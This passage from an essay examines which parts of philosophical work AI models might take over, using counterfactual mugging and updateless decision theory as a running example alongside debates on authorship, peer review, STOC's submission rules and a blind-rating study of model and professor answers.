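| Weighing cases against principles | Does the sense that paying is foolish outweigh the policy's higher average? |
| Accepting or rejecting axioms | If attractive principles conflict, which one should go? |
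| Directing attention | Which of the model's many arguments should people read? |

People may be doing some of these tasks only because current models do them badly. To find out which, we can imagine a model that never reasons badly and ask whether it would still need anything from us. This is safer than forecasting what AI will never do because, as AI Impacts' *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* points out, people who make such forecasts in public often have to correct them within months.

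### Choosing a problem

People will almost certainly never meet this predictor, so the problem matters only for what we can learn from it about other questions. An engineer designing an AI agent that others can inspect may want to know whether the agent should stick to policies that do well on average. A philosopher may want to know whether "rational" describes acts or policies. Someone who wants advice about their own life can probably ignore the problem.

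Models have been poor at choosing problems. *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (Ye, Moore and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 21 professional philosophers, who did not find models useful, partly because the models lacked initiative. Strohmaier, who is optimistic about AI, also writes that models tend to dwell on minor technical points. Better models may well overcome this weakness. One might, for example, recommend working on counterfactual mugging because a result would also help with bargaining between agents.

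Even a model that made no mistakes could not rank problems without information about what people want the answers for. It could get this by questioning them, or guess it from what they have written. People might then only need to state their aim.

### Checking a definition

What UDT recommends can depend on how much evidence the agent sets aside. Suppose the agent learned about the predictor before seeing how the coin landed. Based only on what the agent knew between those two moments, a policy of paying gains an average of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, while a policy of refusing gains nothing.

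Before the agent knew about the predictor, it might have thought another world equally likely, in which nobody asks for money and an eccentric gives $10,000 to anyone who *would* refuse such a request. From this earlier standpoint, paying is worth half of $4,950, or $2,475, and refusing is worth half of $10,000, or $5,000, so the agent should refuse. Paying is better only if the predictor's world is more than about twice as likely as the eccentric's.

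Dai's formula sums over every possible history, so it takes the earlier standpoint. One supporter of paying could defend the formula by arguing that worlds that reward refusal are much less likely. Another could change it so that the agent keeps its knowledge of the predictor. Both versions fit the informal description of UDT, and Lean could verify the arithmetic for either.

A good model could find this ambiguity and describe a case where the two versions give different results, which is most of the effort. The supporters would then have to say which version they meant. If they had never thought about it, they would have no intention for the model to discover, although it might predict what they would decide. People will therefore probably keep this task, but it could take them much less time, because they could answer a few well-chosen questions instead of reading formal definitions line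 by line.

### Weighing cases against principles

Many people feel that handing over $100 for nothing is foolish, but this conflicts with the principle that one should do what one would have wanted to bind oneself to do. A model can test both the intuition and the principle by varying the case. For example, if the predictor is perfect and each dollar is worth the same to the agent, UDT recommends paying any sum below $10,000. Someone who would pay $100 but not $9,999 either isn't following UDT or doesn't value each dollar equally. A model could give a philosopher fifty such variants in an afternoon and point out which answers conflict.

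Strohmaier expects work like this to let AI systems drive much of philosophy, and he thinks existing technology is enough. His main reason is that questions in one area of philosophy often depend on answers in others, so a system has a large advantage if it can search many debates at once, formalize published theories and construct counterexamples. It does not need good prose or great originality. He considers decision theory one of the most promising areas because it offers ways to verify results. Elsewhere, he expects models to help establish which positions can reach a "rational equilibrium." He acknowledges that there are no well-documented cases yet of AI solving a philosophical problem.

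Paying and refusing might both belong to positions in equilibrium. One philosopher might keep the principle and accept paying $9,999, while another keeps the intuition and accepts that agents who would refuse do worse on average. A model that mapped both positions perfectly would show each philosopher the drawback of their view, but they would still have to decide which drawback to accept.

Kaufman doubts that such disagreements ever end, since there has been credible disagreement on every significant subject for millennia. A commenter replies that this is a selection effect. Philosophers used to argue whether matter consists of atoms and whether the universe had a beginning, and such questions largely left philosophy once people made progress on them. If there is likewise a fact about whether it is rational to pay, a better reasoner might find it.

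Even if a language model made progress on an open problem in decision theory, we would have trouble recognizing it. A model's intuitions may reflect its training, as with Kimi. Human intuitions are not obviously better, since our ancestors did not live among reliable predictors. In counterfactual mugging, if there is no fact about whether one should pay, and the answer depends on whether one cares about what would have happened on tails, then the choice is up to the person whose $100 is at stake.

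### Accepting axioms, and understanding why

One principle is to choose the act with the best expected results given everything you now know. Another is to carry out any plan that you rightly judged best before learning more. After heads, the researcher should refuse under the first principle and pay under the second, so nobody can accept both without exceptions. A model could help find less obvious conflicts. Could the researcher also ask the model which principle to reject, and simply believe its answer?

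Unlike mathematicians, philosophers rarely defer in this way. LSE's *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) summarizes a paper by Lewis Ross, who calls his fellow philosophers notoriously skeptical about deferring to each other's published findings. Ross suggests looking for progress within small research communities instead of across the profession. By that standard, the people who work on UDT may have made progress on whether to pay, even if most decision theorists remain unconvinced.

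One reason not to defer to a model is that it has no track record on disputed axioms. Another is that philosophy may aim at understanding, which nobody can have for someone else. The philosophers Daniel Greco and Daniel Groll debated this in the comments on the Daily Nous post *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* Greco thinks a philosophy paper is valuable for the understanding it gives readers, whoever wrote it. He compares philosophers to a doctor who finds meaning in cancer research, and says it would be perverse for the doctor to hope that nobody else finds a cure.

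Groll answers that better philosophy papers are pointless if people cannot appreciate them, whereas a cure helps even patients who know nothing about how it works. He also worries that people who leave philosophy to AI will lose the ability to appreciate it, because that ability comes largely from doing philosophy. Greco replies that he never expected to have insights like Gödel's or Turing's but loved learning about theirs. He still had to work through proofs himself to learn mathematics, and he thinks philosophy could become similar.

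They agree that readers must understand the work for themselves, but disagree about how well that understanding would survive if people no longer made the discoveries. Mathematics may soon provide some evidence. If mathematicians remain good at following proofs once models do most of the proving, Groll's worry will look less serious.

How much this matters for the example depends on the aim. A company building a negotiating agent mainly needs the agent to behave well, and could rely on a trustworthy verdict about whether to pay without understanding the reasons for it. A researcher who wants to know *why* it is rational to pay, if it is, would learn almost nothing from the verdict alone.

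### Which arguments deserve attention

A model could write hundreds of arguments about whether to pay, far more than anyone wants to read. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks readers may reasonably use authorship to choose among them. In a post quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, he argues that when an expert has written a text, that is evidence that its view is worth considering, even if a model could have produced the same words. He calls this evidence about evidence. Expert authorship does not make the argument sounder, but readers don't have time to check every argument.

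Schwitzgebel also doubts that an expert's approval can make a model's text as trustworthy as the expert's own writing. We search for the right word when writing but easily accept an approximate one when reading. In counterfactual mugging, "you would have wanted to pay" and "you want to have been someone who would pay" sound alike, but a person who has just seen heads might accept only one of them.

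Some commenters object that publication already provides the evidence. Dale Miller thinks an article's appearance in a leading journal is such a strong reason to read it that its authorship no longer matters so much. Another commenter replies that published papers vary greatly in quality, and that authors have usually thought harder about the topic than the referees. Suppose 20% of experts' arguments are good but only 2% of a model's are, and referees approve 80% of good arguments and 10% of bad ones. An approved argument is then 67% likely to be good if an expert wrote it and 14% likely if the model did. So authorship can still matter after review, but only while models' arguments are worse on average than experts'.

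At the moment, human judgment is probably still needed to tell which AI-written papers are promising. Kenny Easwaran, a journal editor, wrote in the same discussion as Greco and Groll that he had suspected about a dozen submissions of being largely AI-written, and found one promising enough to send to a referee. His sample may understate the quality of AI-written papers, because good ones are less likely to arouse suspicion.

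In *Publishing Robots*, Eva, Hadsell and Huitt argue that journals should strongly consider publishing any excellent paper by an AI. They imagine someone who writes an excellent paper in his sleep. They think journals should publish it because a journal's main purpose is to spread excellent philosophy, not to reward a particular way of producing it. They answer the objection that AI is an unreliable author by saying that a philosophy article should contain the grounds for its own conclusions, so readers need not trust its author.

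That is a good answer to whether an argument is sound, but a reader has to study the argument to benefit from it. Eva and colleagues address the shortage of time separately, with a "Sponsorship Model" in which at least one person must vouch for each AI-written paper and journals limit submissions, for example by letting each philosopher sponsor one a year. Goldstein did more than a sponsor has to for the article that Claude mostly wrote for him, since he also supplied its thesis.

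Even journals that agree with Schwitzgebel would find it hard to require human authorship. Eli Alshanetsky, another commenter, points out that there is no public way to verify it, so journals would have to rely on authors' promises and editors' hunches.

### A conference with too many theorems

Theoretical computer science already faces this shortage of attention, because models can prove many of its theorems. One of its leading conferences, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, its organizers thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new limits. They adopted limits, but STOC's public list still shows 1,665 papers. If three people read each paper, each of the committee's 99 members would have about 50 to read, up from 24, although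 outside reviewers do some of the reading.

The organizers' concern is that AI makes it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. So they did not ban AI, which authors and reviewers may both use, but changed what they ask of people:

- Each author may appear on at most five submissions.
- Submissions are public and carry the authors' names.
- STOC's *Call for Papers* requires every author to be human and to take responsibility for the work.
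- An author must explain the paper in a video, usually 20 to 30 minutes long.

An author may use AI to prepare the slides but must give the talk personally and appear on screen. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. STOC could therefore reject a correct proof of an important theorem because no author can explain it. Bob might also be unable to explain the paper he wrote in his sleep.

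The rule makes sense for a conference, where people also learn from each other, but less sense as a test of whether the theorem is worth knowing. If a model proved something important about logical counterfactuals and nobody could yet explain the proof, it would be better to publish the result and look for someone who could.

Checking will probably get easier as models improve and more papers come with Lean proofs, but people's time for understanding the results will not grow at the same rate. A better model could recommend what to read, but its recommendations would still have to depend on what the reader wants to understand. The philosopher Eric Schliesser, quoted in News For Wombats' *Philosophy and the robot overlords* (2026), expects that models will eventually edit, referee and summarize professional philosophy papers, and effectively be their only readers. Eva and colleagues want people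 to stay involved in reviewing because they fear that AI philosophy could otherwise drift away from questions that people care about.

### Whether people are fair judges

*Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 16 scholars who narrowed their idea of philosophical thinking over three years also rated anonymous answers to philosophical questions. Each year the scholars proposed questions that they thought would best separate human answers from a model's. Eleven philosophy professors answered one question each, and a model answered them all. The scholars then scored the answers from 1 to 5, using criteria they had designed.

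| Year | Model | Model's average score | Professors' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the model led on all six criteria, by the most on coherence (4.7 to 4.0) and the least on originality (3.8 to 3.6). Yet in interviews the same scholars denied that AI could really think philosophically. One said that AI "has no real philosophical problems" because philosophy grows out of embodied experience of the world.

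The numbers are less decisive than they look. The raters included undergraduates, and a few participants dropped out. Meng and colleagues describe their data analysis as ongoing and give no margins of error. The professors may also have put little effort into their single answers. Polished writing could have raised a model's scores on every criterion, as it may have when Qwen rated bad critiques.

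The published version of the study, which Weinberg quotes, calls the gap between interviews and ratings a "failure of expectation calibration," because the scholars did not update their beliefs as the model's answers improved. This explanation treats the blind ratings as the better measure. The earlier version also raises the opposite possibility, that the criteria left out things the scholars valued, such as a willingness to question premises.

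A fair standard for judging models' work should at least apply to people's work too. Nobody has lived through counterfactual mugging, so requiring lived experience would rule out the human literature on it and anything a model wrote. Willingness to question premises is a more promising criterion. A writer arguing for or against paying might ask whether an agent should set aside its knowledge that the predictor exists, and a rater could credit that question without knowing who wrote it.
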